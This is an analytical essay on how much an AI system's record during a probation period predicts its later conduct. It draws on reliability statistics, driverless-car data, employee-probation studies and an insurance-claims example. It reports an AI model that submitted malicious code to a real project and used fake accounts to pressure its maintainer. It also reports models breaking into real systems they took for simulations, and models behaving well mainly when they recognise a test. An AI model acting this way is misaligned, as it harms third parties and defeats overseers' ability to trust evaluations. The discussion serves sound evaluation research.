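Aircraft makers have long faced a harder version of this problem. Regulators expect some catastrophic failures to happen less than once in a billion flying hours. This target is reasonable, since Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that it would still leave about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But it is hard to show that a particular system meets the target.

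They considered a program that has run for some time, t, without failing, and an observer who has no other evidence about it. If the failure rate is constant, the chance that it will survive a further period s is:

t ÷ (t + s)

A program that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running that long again without failing. After 1,000 hours without a failure, for example, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To have an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it would first have to run without failing for a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years.

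Finding and fixing faults doesn't avoid the problem, because the faults that remain are the ones that rarely cause failures. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the average time between failures rose by a factor of 3.6 while total testing time rose by a factor of nearly 12. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

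In practice, engineers always have some other evidence. They may have kept the design simple, proved parts of it correct or built similar systems before. This helps less than people expect. If a company's last ten systems all met a very strict standard, and there is no other reason to trust its methods, the formula Littlewood and Strigini use gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next one will too. The remaining 8 per cent chance that it won't is far too high for an aircraft.

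Strigini (2025) made a similar point in slides for an engineering workshop. Suppose engineers are 90 per cent sure that a system's chance of an accident per mission is one in 10 million, but it could be one in 100 if they are wrong. The overall chance is then about one in 1,000, almost entirely because they might be wrong. He suggests preparing a second, weaker safety argument that would still hold if the first failed. If that argument showed that the risk was at most one in 10,000, the overall chance would fall to about one in 100,000.

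Another solution is to depend less on the software. British guidelines for nuclear power told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it was needed, so plants had to have separate protection. The insurer could similarly have an adjuster approve every refusal of a claim for a destroyed house, even after the AI has qualified to refuse small claims alone.

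### Driverless cars

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applies the same mathematics to driverless cars. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to travel 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they were at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

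That is the minimum, because it assumes no deaths. If the cars were 20 per cent safer than human drivers, and the researchers wanted an 80 per cent chance of proving it, the fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take 500 years. Less serious outcomes take far fewer miles to study. To show that they match the human rates of reported injuries and crashes, the cars would need to drive only 3.9 million miles without an injury and 1.6 million without a crash.

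Kalra and Paddock estimated that a fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles to measure its death rate to within 20 per cent, which would take 100 cars centuries. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to an engineers' mailing list, called this timescale "just silly". He asked why anyone would assume a fleet of 100 cars, and calculated that 100,000 cars driving for an hour on 250 days a year could cover the distance in 14 years. He is right about the time, but a company that puts 100,000 cars on public roads to find out whether they are safe has already exposed the public to most of the risk. Kalra and Paddock doubted that anyone could establish safety before public use, and suggested pilot studies as an intermediate step.

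Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has since supplied much of the missing evidence. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver in the five metropolitan areas it analysed, almost exactly the minimum that Kalra and Paddock had calculated. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer crashes that caused injury than human drivers would have been over the same distance, and 95 per cent fewer that caused serious injury or death.

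The injury result is very unlikely to be luck. Waymo estimates that its cars avoided 841 injury crashes, which implies that they had about 185 where human drivers would have had about 1,025. Serious crashes are rarer, but the gap is still large. Over about 220 million miles through March, Waymo reported 94 per cent fewer serious crashes, or 47 fewer, which implies about three where human drivers would have had about 50. The upper bound for three crashes is 7.8, so the true reduction would be at least about 84 per cent if the estimate for human drivers is right.

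The evidence on deaths alone is much weaker. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 270 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would barely distinguish Waymo's cars from average drivers. We can reasonably expect a car with far fewer serious crashes to kill fewer people too, but this is an inference from other outcomes.

Waymo counts every crash its cars are involved in, whoever was at fault, which avoids arguments about blame. According to Quartz, the research has been peer reviewed and the company sends its crash data to federal safety authorities, but analysts object that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Waymo's safety page compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets, so the figures are poor evidence about safety on motorways.

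When Waymo enters a new city, it first limits who can ride rather than relying only on its record elsewhere. It planned to carry only employees at first in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. In Houston, it opened the service to people from a waiting list in February 2026 and carried more than 100,000 of them before admitting everyone in August.

### Letting a safe record justify the next step

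Going by stages like this seems sensible, but a company needs to know how large the next stage can be. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) worked out an answer in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. In what they call confidence bootstrapping, some initial confidence justifies a little operation, which provides evidence to justify more. They ask whether a system will probably get through the next period without a mishap, rather than whether it is safe enough for its whole life.

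Suppose the insurer's software is meant to block any payment above £5,000 unless a clerk has approved it. A mishap is an unapproved payment above that limit that gets through. The block is simple, and after testing it the engineers are 92 per cent confident that it has no fault. The AI then handles 1,200 claims without a mishap.

Bishop and colleagues start with this prior confidence, P. If there is a fault, it has some chance, x, of staying hidden throughout the first period. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability after new evidence, gives the chance of getting through a further period k times as long:

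chance of no mishap = (P + (1 − P) × xᵏ⁺¹) ÷ (P + (1 − P) × x)

The numerator is the chance that the system gets through both periods, and the denominator is the chance it gets through the first. Nobody knows x, so the calculation uses the value that gives the lowest answer. In the example, P is 90 per cent and k is 5. The worst fault then has about a 31 per cent chance of appearing in the first period and an 84 per cent chance in the second. It is the worst because a more frequent fault would probably have appeared already, and a rarer one would probably stay hidden for longer. Even under this worst-case assumption, the chance of no mishap in the second period is 94 per cent.

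They also calculated how much prior confidence an operator needs if it wants a 95 per cent chance of no mishap:

| Length of the next period, compared with the past one | Prior confidence needed |
|---|---|
| One-fifth as long | 50% |
| Equally long | 82% |
| 5 times as long | 92% |
| 100 times as long | 95% |

The insurer can therefore let the AI handle another 6,000 claims. If these also go well, the record will contain 7,200, which justifies another 36,000. However long this continues, the total chance of a mishap can't exceed the insurer's initial 8 per cent doubt. The last row of the table shows that if an operator wants to go very far beyond its experience, nearly all its confidence has to come from what it believed at the start.

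Growth uses up the permission faster. Permission for 6,000 claims lasts three months at 2,000 claims a month, but only nine days at 20,000 a month, which leaves very little time to notice trouble. In one example from Bishop and colleagues, a company tests five vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month, and the safe period immediately falls to about ten months. If the company adds only three a month for the first year of production, the safe period never falls below about 15 months.

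*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) includes confidence bootstrapping in its survey of ways to assess driverless cars. But the method depends on several assumptions:

- The operator has good reason to believe that the system may have no dangerous fault.
- Neither the system nor its use changes.
- Past cases are a fair sample of future ones.
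- Mishaps in different cases are independent and equally likely.
- No mishap has happened yet.

The first condition, that the system may have no faults, is the hardest for AI to satisfy. Bishop and colleagues think that a simple safety device might be free of faults, but that a complex system based on machine learning will not be. An operator can instead assume that such a system has a very low failure rate, but then the basic calculation is accurate only for short periods. Careful engineers can also be badly wrong about whether a system has faults. Early Space Shuttle software had a one in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

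After a single mishap, the method gives no confidence. This is right for the block on large payments, because one unapproved payment proves that the block has a fault. It would be far too strict for wrong refusals of small claims, which the insurer expects now and then. The method therefore works best for serious failures that a separate safeguard is supposed to make impossible, while the earlier tests are better for ordinary errors.

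### Dependent cases

All these formulas give wrong results if the cases are too similar. Suppose the insurer's 1,200 claims consist of 24 types with 50 claims each, and the correlation between the AI's results on two claims of the same type is 0.1, a fairly weak link. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent cases by dividing the total by 1 + (50 − 1) × 0.1, or 5.9. The 1,200 claims then provide only as much evidence as about 200 independent ones. If the AI made no mistakes, the upper bound on its error rate would be about 1.5 per cent instead of 0.25 per cent.

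Researchers can allow for similarity between test cases when they analyse the results. *AgentS4D* (2026), a set of safety tests for AI agents, contains many cases derived from 76 original tasks. To estimate the uncertainty in its results, the researchers drew 76 tasks at random, with repeats allowed, and calculated the failure rate across all the cases derived from them. They did this 5,000 times and looked at how much the rate varied. If they had drawn individual cases instead, they would have treated close copies as independent evidence.

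*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when an operator isn't sure whether cases are independent, a longer run without failures can eventually reduce confidence in the system. A spotless record could mean that the system is excellent or that the tests keep repeating each other, and the second explanation can become more plausible as the run gets longer. A few scattered failures would be evidence that the tests vary. If an AI passes thousands of tests without one mistake, the insurer should be suspicious and look at whether the tests are any good.

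### Changing use

A failure rate depends on both the system and the cases it handles. Suppose the AI gets 1 per cent of ordinary claims wrong and 20 per cent of storm claims. If storm claims make up 5 per cent of the total, its overall error rate is just under 2 per cent. In a stormy month when they make up 40 per cent, the same AI has an error rate of 8.6 per cent.

*CUBICS* (2026) proposes estimating a driverless car's failure rate separately for each kind of situation. If the insurer did this, it could predict the bad month by combining the two rates with a weather forecast. It could also let the AI handle ordinary claims and keep storm claims for the clerks.

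Old evidence keeps some value in a new setting, but often not much. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a numerical example in which a driverless car moves to an area where hazardous situations are less common. Even so, 1,000 clean scenarios in the old area count for only about 120 in the new one. That figure depends on the example's assumptions about the two areas, so it does not apply generally. A repair to the system also raises the question of how much of the earlier count still applies.

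### Severity hidden in an average

Suppose two AIs each process 1,200 insurance claims and make 12 mistakes. The first underpays 12 customers by £50. The second underpays 11 by £50 and wrongly refuses £300,000 to a family whose house has burnt down. Both have an error rate of 1 per cent, but the second has done about 500 times as much financial damage.

It is better to set separate limits for minor and grave mistakes. Counting pounds lost instead of mistakes would also reveal the difference in severity, but one enormous claim could then decide the result of the trial. Waymo makes a similar distinction by reporting injury crashes and serious-injury crashes separately. The drawback, also visible in Waymo's figures, is that there is always the least evidence about the worst outcomes.

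### A standard chosen after the results

Statistical guarantees also assume that people chose the test before they saw the data. Suppose the insurer measures wrong refusals, underpayments, complaints, speed and successful appeals, and a mediocre AI has a 5 per cent chance of passing each by luck. If the five results are independent and the insurer promotes the AI for passing any one of them, the AI has a 23 per cent chance of being promoted by luck.

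People can adjust a trial's rules to suit its results without meaning to cheat. A manager may leave out two weeks of storms because they were "not typical", or decide that a 91 per cent agreement rate is good after the AI has achieved it. Either decision might be correct, but nobody can tell afterwards whether the manager would have made it if the results had been different. Before the trial, the insurer can avoid most of this by writing down the main measure, the pass mark and the claims it will exclude. If it later finds a good reason to change them, it should apply the new standard to new claims.

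### Absolute standards and human ones

An absolute standard sets a fixed limit on errors, such as 1 per cent of claims. A comparative standard requires the AI to be no worse than a competent person. The comparative standard is often fairer, because it accounts for difficult cases and for how badly people do the job now. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of robotic surgery, where a robot that is only moderately reliable could still make patients safer if human surgeons often fail.

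But proving that an AI is "no worse" can take a surprising number of cases. The insurer's exit rule compares 1,200 claims handled by the AI with 1,200 handled by clerks, and the AI passes if its error rate is no more than one percentage point higher. If the clerks' true error rate is 3 per cent, an equally good AI has about a 7 per cent chance of failing through bad luck. An AI with a true rate of 4 per cent passes half the time, and one with a true rate of 5 per cent passes about one time in ten.

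Under a stricter approach, called a non-inferiority test, the AI passes only if the results rule out a true gap of more than one point. With 1,200 claims in each group, the AI would have to make about two fewer mistakes than the clerks to pass. The insurer would need about 3,600 claims in each group to give an equally good AI an 80 per cent chance of passing, and these would take nine months to collect instead of three. The existing rule is probably good enough for small claims, since an adjuster can quickly correct a wrong refusal and the next stage involves only 2,000 claims a month, but the stricter test would be worth the wait before the AI takes over everything.

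The insurer also has to decide which people to compare the AI with. Kalra and Paddock used the average for all American drivers, including those who were drunk, distracted or exhausted. Alcohol was a factor in 41 per cent of fatal crashes. If a sober, attentive driver causes half as many deaths per mile as the average driver, the minimum distance needed to show that a driverless car matches that standard doubles to 550 million miles. The human death rate also changes. In the United States it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars became safer, so a driverless car that matched the human rate at the start of a long trial might be worse than it by the end.

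A very high standard of evidence also has drawbacks. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) suggests that if governments allowed driverless cars on the road early, the cars might improve faster and save more lives overall. It also warns that a public backlash after a crash could stop the industry altogether. The argument for starting early is weaker when the people who bear the risk have not agreed to it, such as pedestrians, or insurance customers who don't know that an AI is deciding their claims.

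Even a clear human benchmark can leave room for dispute if a system can fail in more than one way. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about alarm systems, which can miss a danger or raise a false alarm. They argue that the risk of a new alarm is fairly easy to assess only if the alarm behaves almost exactly like the old one. The insurer's AI might wrongly refuse fewer honest customers than the clerks do but pay more fraudulent claims. Whether that is "no worse" depends on how many fraudulent payments the insurer would accept to spare one honest customer a wrongful refusal, so the insurer needs a separate limit for each kind of mistake.

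## Whether conduct on probation predicts conduct afterwards

An insurer that promotes its AI after 1,200 good decisions expects the later decisions to be about as good. Economists have checked whether employers are right to expect the same of people who pass a trial period.

A trial period can improve conduct while it lasts in two ways. It can sort people, because the employer sees how each newcomer works and keeps the good ones. It can also give them an incentive to behave well, because the employer can easily dismiss them. A good record alone doesn't show which of these produced it. Only sorting is a reason to lift the restrictions. A clerk who is careful by habit will probably stay careful without them, but if he is careful because his manager can sack him, his good record is a reason to let the manager keep that power.

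### Absences at an Italian bank

In *The effect of employment protection on worker effort*, Ichino and Riphahn (2005) followed 545 men and 313 women whom a large Italian bank hired for office jobs between 1993 and 1995. The bank could dismiss them at will for the first 12 weeks. After that, Italian law protected them unusually well, because a big employer that lost a dismissal case had to take the worker back and pay the missed wages.

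Ichino and Riphahn (2004), in *Absenteeism and employment protection*, counted new staff's days off sick for a year. The staff missed 0.68 per cent of working time on probation and 1.50 per cent afterwards, equivalent to less than two days a year compared with nearly four. The gap stayed almost the same after adjusting for season, branch, and the workers' age and education.

The same people were absent more after probation than during it, so the departure of weak workers cannot explain the change. Absences jumped when the protection began, especially among men. If newcomers had been taking more time off as they learned what their colleagues got away with, absences would have risen gradually.

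The two economists explain this with a simple model. An extra day off is worth something to a worker, but it raises the risk of dismissal. Workers take time off until the two balance:

value of one more day off = (1 − p) × added risk of dismissal × cost of losing the job

Here p is the strength of the legal protection, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). When probation ends, p rises, the right-hand side shrinks, and more time off becomes worthwhile. The bank evidently kept recording absences after probation, since the researchers had the figures, but it had lost most of its power to act on them. An operator that keeps counting an AI's errors but gives up the power to withdraw it would be in a similar position.

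Ichino and Riphahn point out that people who come to work ill may infect their colleagues or take longer to recover. Some of the high attendance during probation may therefore have harmed the bank.

Twelve weeks of attendance are also weak evidence about one person. An average employee would miss 0.4 days in that time at the lower rate and 0.9 at the higher rate, so many people would miss no days at either rate.

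If the bank knew from earlier recruits that absences roughly double after probation, it could still use the probation record by allowing for that increase when it judged the next group. But an insurer with its first AI has no earlier systems to learn from.

### Weaker evidence from Germany

In Germany, employers can dismiss people much more easily during their first six months. In *Behavioral Effects of Probation Periods*, Riphahn and Thalmaier (1999) looked for a jump in absences after this period, using 799 survey responses from people in the first year of a job. The survey showed whether someone had missed at least one day of work in the calendar year, but not when, so they compared people who had started at different times. Among those who had been in the job for five or six months by the end of the year, 29 per cent had missed at least one day, compared with 43 per cent of those who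 had been there for seven or eight months.

Part of that gap comes from the extra time. If people fall ill at a steady rate, two more months would raise 29 per cent to about 38. The remaining difference could easily be due to chance. Among office staff in the public sector, where a six-month probation is most standard, the figure rose from 29 to 75 per cent, but those two groups contained only 17 and 20 people. It was down to 40 per cent among people with 11 or 12 months in the job, which is odd if people simply relax after the sixth month. Riphahn and Thalmaier acknowledge that the groups were small and that they did not know for certain who had been on a six-month probation. Their results point in the same direction as the Italian ones but add little evidence.

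Consequences can also change long after a trial period. German public employees become almost impossible to dismiss once they are 40 and have 15 years' service. In the survey data that Ichino and Riphahn used, these workers missed 16.1 days of work a year, while other public employees missed 10.3. Age explains some of the difference, but a gap of nearly four days remained after adjusting for age, health, education and type of job.

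### How quickly employers learn

Some sorting happens before anyone starts work. In *Employment Probation as a Sorting Mechanism*, Loh (1994) used a survey of American employers and found that people who took jobs with a probation period tended to be more efficient, and less likely to quit, than people who took jobs without one. Loh's explanation is that people who doubt they will last do not apply. An AI cannot turn down a job, but a supplier that expects its system to fail may not bid if the insurer announces a three-month trial with a published pass mark.

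Employers learn about workers fairly slowly after hiring them. *The Speed of Employer Learning* (Lange 2007) estimated that employers' initial errors about a worker's productivity take up to three years to fall by half. Lange used a test score that researchers have and employers do not. At first, pay depends heavily on schooling. As employers see what workers can do, pay follows the test score more closely, and the speed of that shift shows how fast employers are learning.

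Ablay and Lange (2022), in *Approaches to Learn about Employer Learning*, repeated the exercise with more data. Using the test score, they found that the errors halved in about three years for Americans born between 1957 and 1964, but took nearly eight for those born between 1980 and 1984. If T is the time it takes to halve the errors, their model implies that after t years the share remaining is:

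T ÷ (T + t)

If T is three years, 92 per cent of the initial error remains after three months and 86 per cent after six months. Removing nine-tenths of it takes 27 years.

These figures are rough. Norwegian data gave halving times of about one year on one measure and seven on another, and an employer may know things about a worker that do not yet show in the worker's pay. Still, the figures suggest that a few months are enough to catch people who are plainly unsuitable but not to rank the rest. An AI can build a record much faster, because it can decide more claims in a day than a clerk does in a year. The larger record helps only if the claims are varied and somebody finds out whether the decisions were right.

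### Teachers' early records

Schools provide some of the best evidence that early performance predicts later performance. *Searching for Effective Teachers with Imperfect Information* (Staiger and Rockoff, 2010) combines research from Los Angeles, New York and elsewhere that judged teachers by how much their pupils' test scores improved. It estimates the reliability of one year's result at 30 to 50 per cent. The rest is noise from things like a disruptive pupil or a dog barking outside on the day of the test.

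At 40 per cent reliability, a teacher who outscores 84 per cent of colleagues in the first year will keep, on average, only 40 per cent of that lead over the mean. About one in five such teachers are actually below average. If the noise differs from year to year, two years of results raise the reliability to 57 per cent and four years raise it to 73 per cent.

A good record might only mean that a teacher had been given easy classes. Researchers in Los Angeles tested this by randomly assigning pairs of teachers in the same school and grade to classrooms. When the teachers' earlier records predicted a one-point gap between their pupils' scores, the actual gap was one point on average. The records were noisy, but they reflected differences between the teachers themselves, not just between their classes.

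Interviews were much less informative. In one New York programme that rated its applicants, an interview rating one standard deviation higher went with a gain in pupils' maths scores less than a tenth as large as the gain from a teacher who was one standard deviation better. In 1997 Los Angeles hired 3,335 elementary teachers, up from at most 1,400 a year, and the new ones were no worse than those hired just before. Apparently the district had not been able to pick out the best applicants earlier, when it hired fewer. This is a good argument for probation in general, because it lets an employer judge people by their work.

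Staiger and Rockoff then simulated a school system that had to grant or refuse tenure, in effect a job for life, after one year. Pupils did best when schools dismissed about 80 per cent of new teachers, even though the measure of performance was noisy. A weak teacher with tenure may affect pupils for decades, whereas a school that wrongly dismisses a good teacher loses only that teacher and can try to find a replacement. The result depends on tenure being permanent. An insurer that keeps enough clerks to take the work back from an AI system can correct a mistaken promotion, so it can accept weaker evidence than a school granting tenure.

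In *Do First Impressions Matter?*, Atteberry, Loeb and Wyckoff followed teachers through their first five years and found that initial performance predicted later performance quite well, particularly for the best and worst teachers. American schools usually granted tenure after two or three years at the time, so five years of data would cover the end of probation for most teachers. But since nearly everyone got tenure, these teachers had less reason than the Italian bank staff to behave differently before getting tenure.

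### What carries over to AI

An AI model does not tire or become complacent, and if the supplier has frozen it, it stays the same after probation. Given the same kinds of cases and the same instructions, it should perform about as well as before. In this respect, its record is better evidence than a clerk's. A frozen model also doesn't improve with practice, whereas new teachers get much better after their first year, so the insurer has less reason to be patient with a poor start.

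The supplier's incentives can still affect the record. A company that wants a long contract may assign its best engineers to the trial, answer every complaint within the hour and adjust the system to the insurer's claims. Once it wins the contract, it may move those engineers to the next customer. The AI's results could then get worse even if the insurer changes nothing. The insurer should record how much support the supplier gives during the trial and require the same level in the contract.

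Training can also produce something like an incentive effect. Developers shape a model by rewarding some of its answers and actions, and they can reward only what they or their software can check. If they reward good conduct mainly in situations that look like tests, the model may learn to behave well mainly in those situations. This can happen even if the model neither fears dismissal nor understands what probation is.

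### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test. The usual worry is that the model will behave better than it would in real use. It may also behave worse, because it treats the people in the test as imaginary.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 an exercise to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left the internet connected. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations in 9 of the 43 runs. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 35 per cent.

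In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted, and replayed the situation in simulation to find out why the model did this.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that, in the replays, the model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said an attack would harm real people when the researchers asked it directly. They found similar results in models from other companies.

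When AISI told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the attack rate did not fall, as it should have if the model attacked only because it thought the target was fictional. Perhaps the model disregarded the information, or perhaps its remarks about a simulation had little to do with its choice of action. Either way, its answers to direct questions predicted its conduct poorly, much as interviews did with teachers.

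Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad conduct as important evidence even when the model has written that it is in a simulation. The same should apply on probation. If the AI wrongly refuses a claim, the insurer should keep the refusal on the record even if the AI's log describes the claim as a probable test.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays, and they also said more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Better training should also help in real use, but an improvement that depends on recognising tests would disappear there.

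An invented example shows how the two explanations could be told apart. An old model attacks in 20 runs out of 100, while a new one attacks in five and mentions a test in 75.

| Explanation | Attacks in the 75 runs that mention a test | Attacks in the other 25 runs |
|---|---|---|
| The new model behaves well only when it recognises a test | 0 | 5 (20 per cent) |
| Training has made it safer everywhere | About 4 (5 per cent) | About 1 (5 per cent) |

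In the first row, the new model is as dangerous as the old one whenever it does not mention a test. Real results would be harder to interpret, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and the runs in which it does mention one may differ in other ways, such as having a less convincing target. Researchers get a clearer answer by changing one clue at a time and keeping the rest of the scenario the same.

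They can also calculate how badly recognition might distort a result. In the worst case, the model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and otherwise behaves as it would in real use. Then:

real rate of misconduct = rate in tests ÷ (1 − share of tests recognised)

If a model behaves well in the half of tests it recognises, and testers see misconduct in 0.5 per cent of all tests, the real rate is 1 per cent. If it recognises nine-tenths, the real rate is 5 per cent. An operator can therefore tolerate some recognition if it allows for it, but a clean result is very weak evidence of good conduct if the model recognises nearly every test.

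Models can also mistake real systems for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security exercises. The people running the exercises had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

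A model that would misbehave only in simulations is therefore still dangerous, because it may mistake a real system for a simulated one. Such cases seem to be rare, since Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. But its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had missed one of the four cases, partly because Anthropic did not know that those exercises had been connected to the internet.

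### Tests built from real use

Many developers would reply that they can make tests more realistic by building them from real work. OpenAI does this by replaying its employees' past programming sessions with a new model. A test with the same messy files and vague requests as ordinary work contains fewer cues that a model could use to distinguish it from real use.

AISI has tried a similar approach with an invented but realistic workplace. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage AI safety research while working as programming assistants inside an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed case of sabotage. AISI called this encouraging initial evidence, but warned that the method might not catch a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when it is confident of success.

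Good behaviour in a realistic test is better evidence than good behaviour in an obviously artificial puzzle, though how much better depends on how realistic the test seemed to the models. Developers can measure this by mixing records of the test with records of real work and asking a model to separate them. If the model does no better than chance, its good behaviour is unlikely to be the result of recognising the test. Developers should repeat the check for each new model, because a later model may recognise a test that an earlier one could not.

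Replays of last year's sessions also cannot include the harder jobs that people will give a better model, because people gave the earlier model jobs they thought it could do.

Probation has an advantage over any constructed test because the cases are real, so the only sign of a trial that an AI could recognise is that somebody will check its decision. The insurer can remove most of that difference by using the same software and instructions during and after the trial, and by waiting until the AI has made its decisions before choosing at random which ones to re-examine. The AI then can't tell which decisions people will check, so it can't behave well only on those. If the insurer keeps checking a random sample after probation, the AI's situation hardly changes when probation ends, so the record should be a better guide to its later conduct.

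### When the reviewer leaves

Results can get worse after probation even if the AI behaves exactly as before, because people are no longer preventing some of its mistakes from doing harm. If an adjuster was catching four out of every five errors in the AI's drafts, an error rate of 1 per cent in the finished work becomes 5 per cent when she stops checking.

Even if an insurer has kept the AI's original drafts, they may look better than the AI's unaided work would. Suppose a claim takes five steps, from reading the policy to calculating the payment, and the AI gets each step wrong 2 per cent of the time. An adjuster corrects each step before the AI begins the next, so the AI always works from a correct file and its recorded error rate is 2 per cent per step. Without these corrections, 9.6 per cent of claims would contain at least one error if the steps are independent. The true figure could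 be higher, because a mistake in the first step may cause others. This is a serious problem for agents that work for hours, since a person who steps in early can keep the rest of the job on course.

Reviewers also do useful things that nobody records. The adjuster may call a customer about a missing date, or notice that three claims in one week describe the same stolen bicycle. The insurer may not learn how much this helped until she has moved to another job.

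People who use the AI's decisions may also rely on it more over time. During probation, a payments clerk may compare the AI's figure with the policy, but after a year without trouble he may copy it without checking. The study of Polish endoscopists suggested that people can become less attentive once they are used to an AI's help, although the Norwegian trial found no clear decline.

Greater trust in an AI can make its errors more harmful even if they are no more common. Suppose that while the AI is on probation, 60 out of every 100 customers it wrongly refuses appeal and win. Once it is established, customers assume it is right, and only 30 out of every 100 do. The AI's error rate has not changed, but the number who never get their money has risen from 40 to 70.

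The cases the AI handles may also change after the trial. During the trial, staff can keep awkward claims away from the AI. If the insurer then cuts the number of clerks, more of those claims will go to the AI because nobody else has time for them. In the Los Angeles random assignments, a teacher's record was a good guide to results in the same school and grade, but Staiger and Rockoff describe the evidence as mixed on whether teaching skill carries over to a different subject, grade or school. Similarly, an AI's good record on easy claims may not carry over to awkward ones.

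Testing without safeguards can also make a system look worse than it would in general use. The AISI exercise ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. The nine bad runs out of 43 therefore do not show how often customers would see such conduct with the safeguards on.

The insurer can measure part of the difference before it commits. Each month, it could choose 200 of the AI's 400 small claims at random and send those decisions out without the adjuster's review. Senior adjusters would re-examine all 400 soon afterwards, without knowing which ones the adjuster had reviewed, and correct any wrong refusals. The difference in error rates between the two halves would show how much her review contributes. This test would not show what happens when customers stop appealing or clerks stop checking, because those habits may take many months to change.

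## Ending the separation, and restarting it

When the insurer's AI has passed its first 1,200 claims, the insurer has to decide which parts of the probation to end. It can lift the restrictions, stop labelling the AI's decisions, and stop counting them separately from the clerks'. These parts have different purposes and can end years apart, though managers may think of them as one event.

| Part | Purpose | When the insurer could end it |
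|---|---|---|
| Restrictions, such as a limit of 2,000 claims a month | Limit the harm while the insurer knows little about the AI | When the results meet the exit rule |
| Labels on the AI's decisions | Alert the staff and customers who read them | When readers have no reason to treat them differently |
| Separate counts | Show whether the AI has become worse than the clerks | Much later, or never |

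The insurer might take the label off its letters to customers after a year but record the AI's version in its own files for as long as it keeps them.

### Four kinds of exit rule

An exit rule can depend on elapsed time, a number of cases, a statistical threshold or somebody's judgement.

| Rule | Example | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | The first year of a US federal job | The time runs out before anyone has looked at enough work |
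| Number of cases | 50,000 test miles for a driverless car | The operator collects easy cases |
| Statistical threshold | Physicians agree with Legion Health's AI on more than 98 per cent of requests | The score improves but the outcome does not |
| Judgement | A regulator decides that a company has fixed a fault | The standard shifts with the pressure on whoever decides |

A time limit is the easiest rule to run because it requires no data, but for the same reason it can end a probation before anyone has learned anything from it. The European Union marks new medicines with a black triangle while regulators monitor them more closely, usually for five years. According to the European Medicines Agency's *List of medicines under additional monitoring*, five medicines left the list in July 2026, all because five years had passed. Unless regulators have ordered further studies, a medicine taken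 by a few hundred people leaves on the same schedule as one taken by millions.

Time limits are useful when harm develops slowly. An AI can decide 10,000 claims in a week, but no court will have ruled on any of them by then. US federal rules for staff who work irregular days combine a time limit with a count of days worked. To complete a one-year probation, these employees must work 260 days, and at least a year must pass.

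California uses a mileage count for driverless vehicles. Under rules from April 2026, a company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to offer a service. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports that each phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. A company could cover 50,000 miles on empty roads in good weather. An earlier draft from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles guarded against this by requiring test miles in the conditions where the company intended to operate.

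Driving 50,000 miles can expose only gross faults, since average human drivers would cover that distance without a reported crash about nine times in ten. California therefore does not rely on mileage alone. Companies must also submit a safety case for officials to judge, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*.

A statistical threshold has the advantage of depending on how good the results are. But people may improve the number without improving the work, for example by cutting wrong refusals with an AI that pays almost everyone.

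Reviewers who use their judgement can consider problems that nobody thought to measure, such as the unease some of OpenAI's testers felt about the flattering version of GPT-4o. But a manager who wants the AI promoted can also use judgement to find reasons for it. The insurer can reduce this risk by using judgement only to hold an AI back. It might require at least six months, 1,200 claims, 50 claims of each common type, and an error rate within one percentage point of the clerks'. An AI would have to meet all these conditions to be promoted, and reviewers could still hold it back if something worried them.

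### What happens if nobody decides

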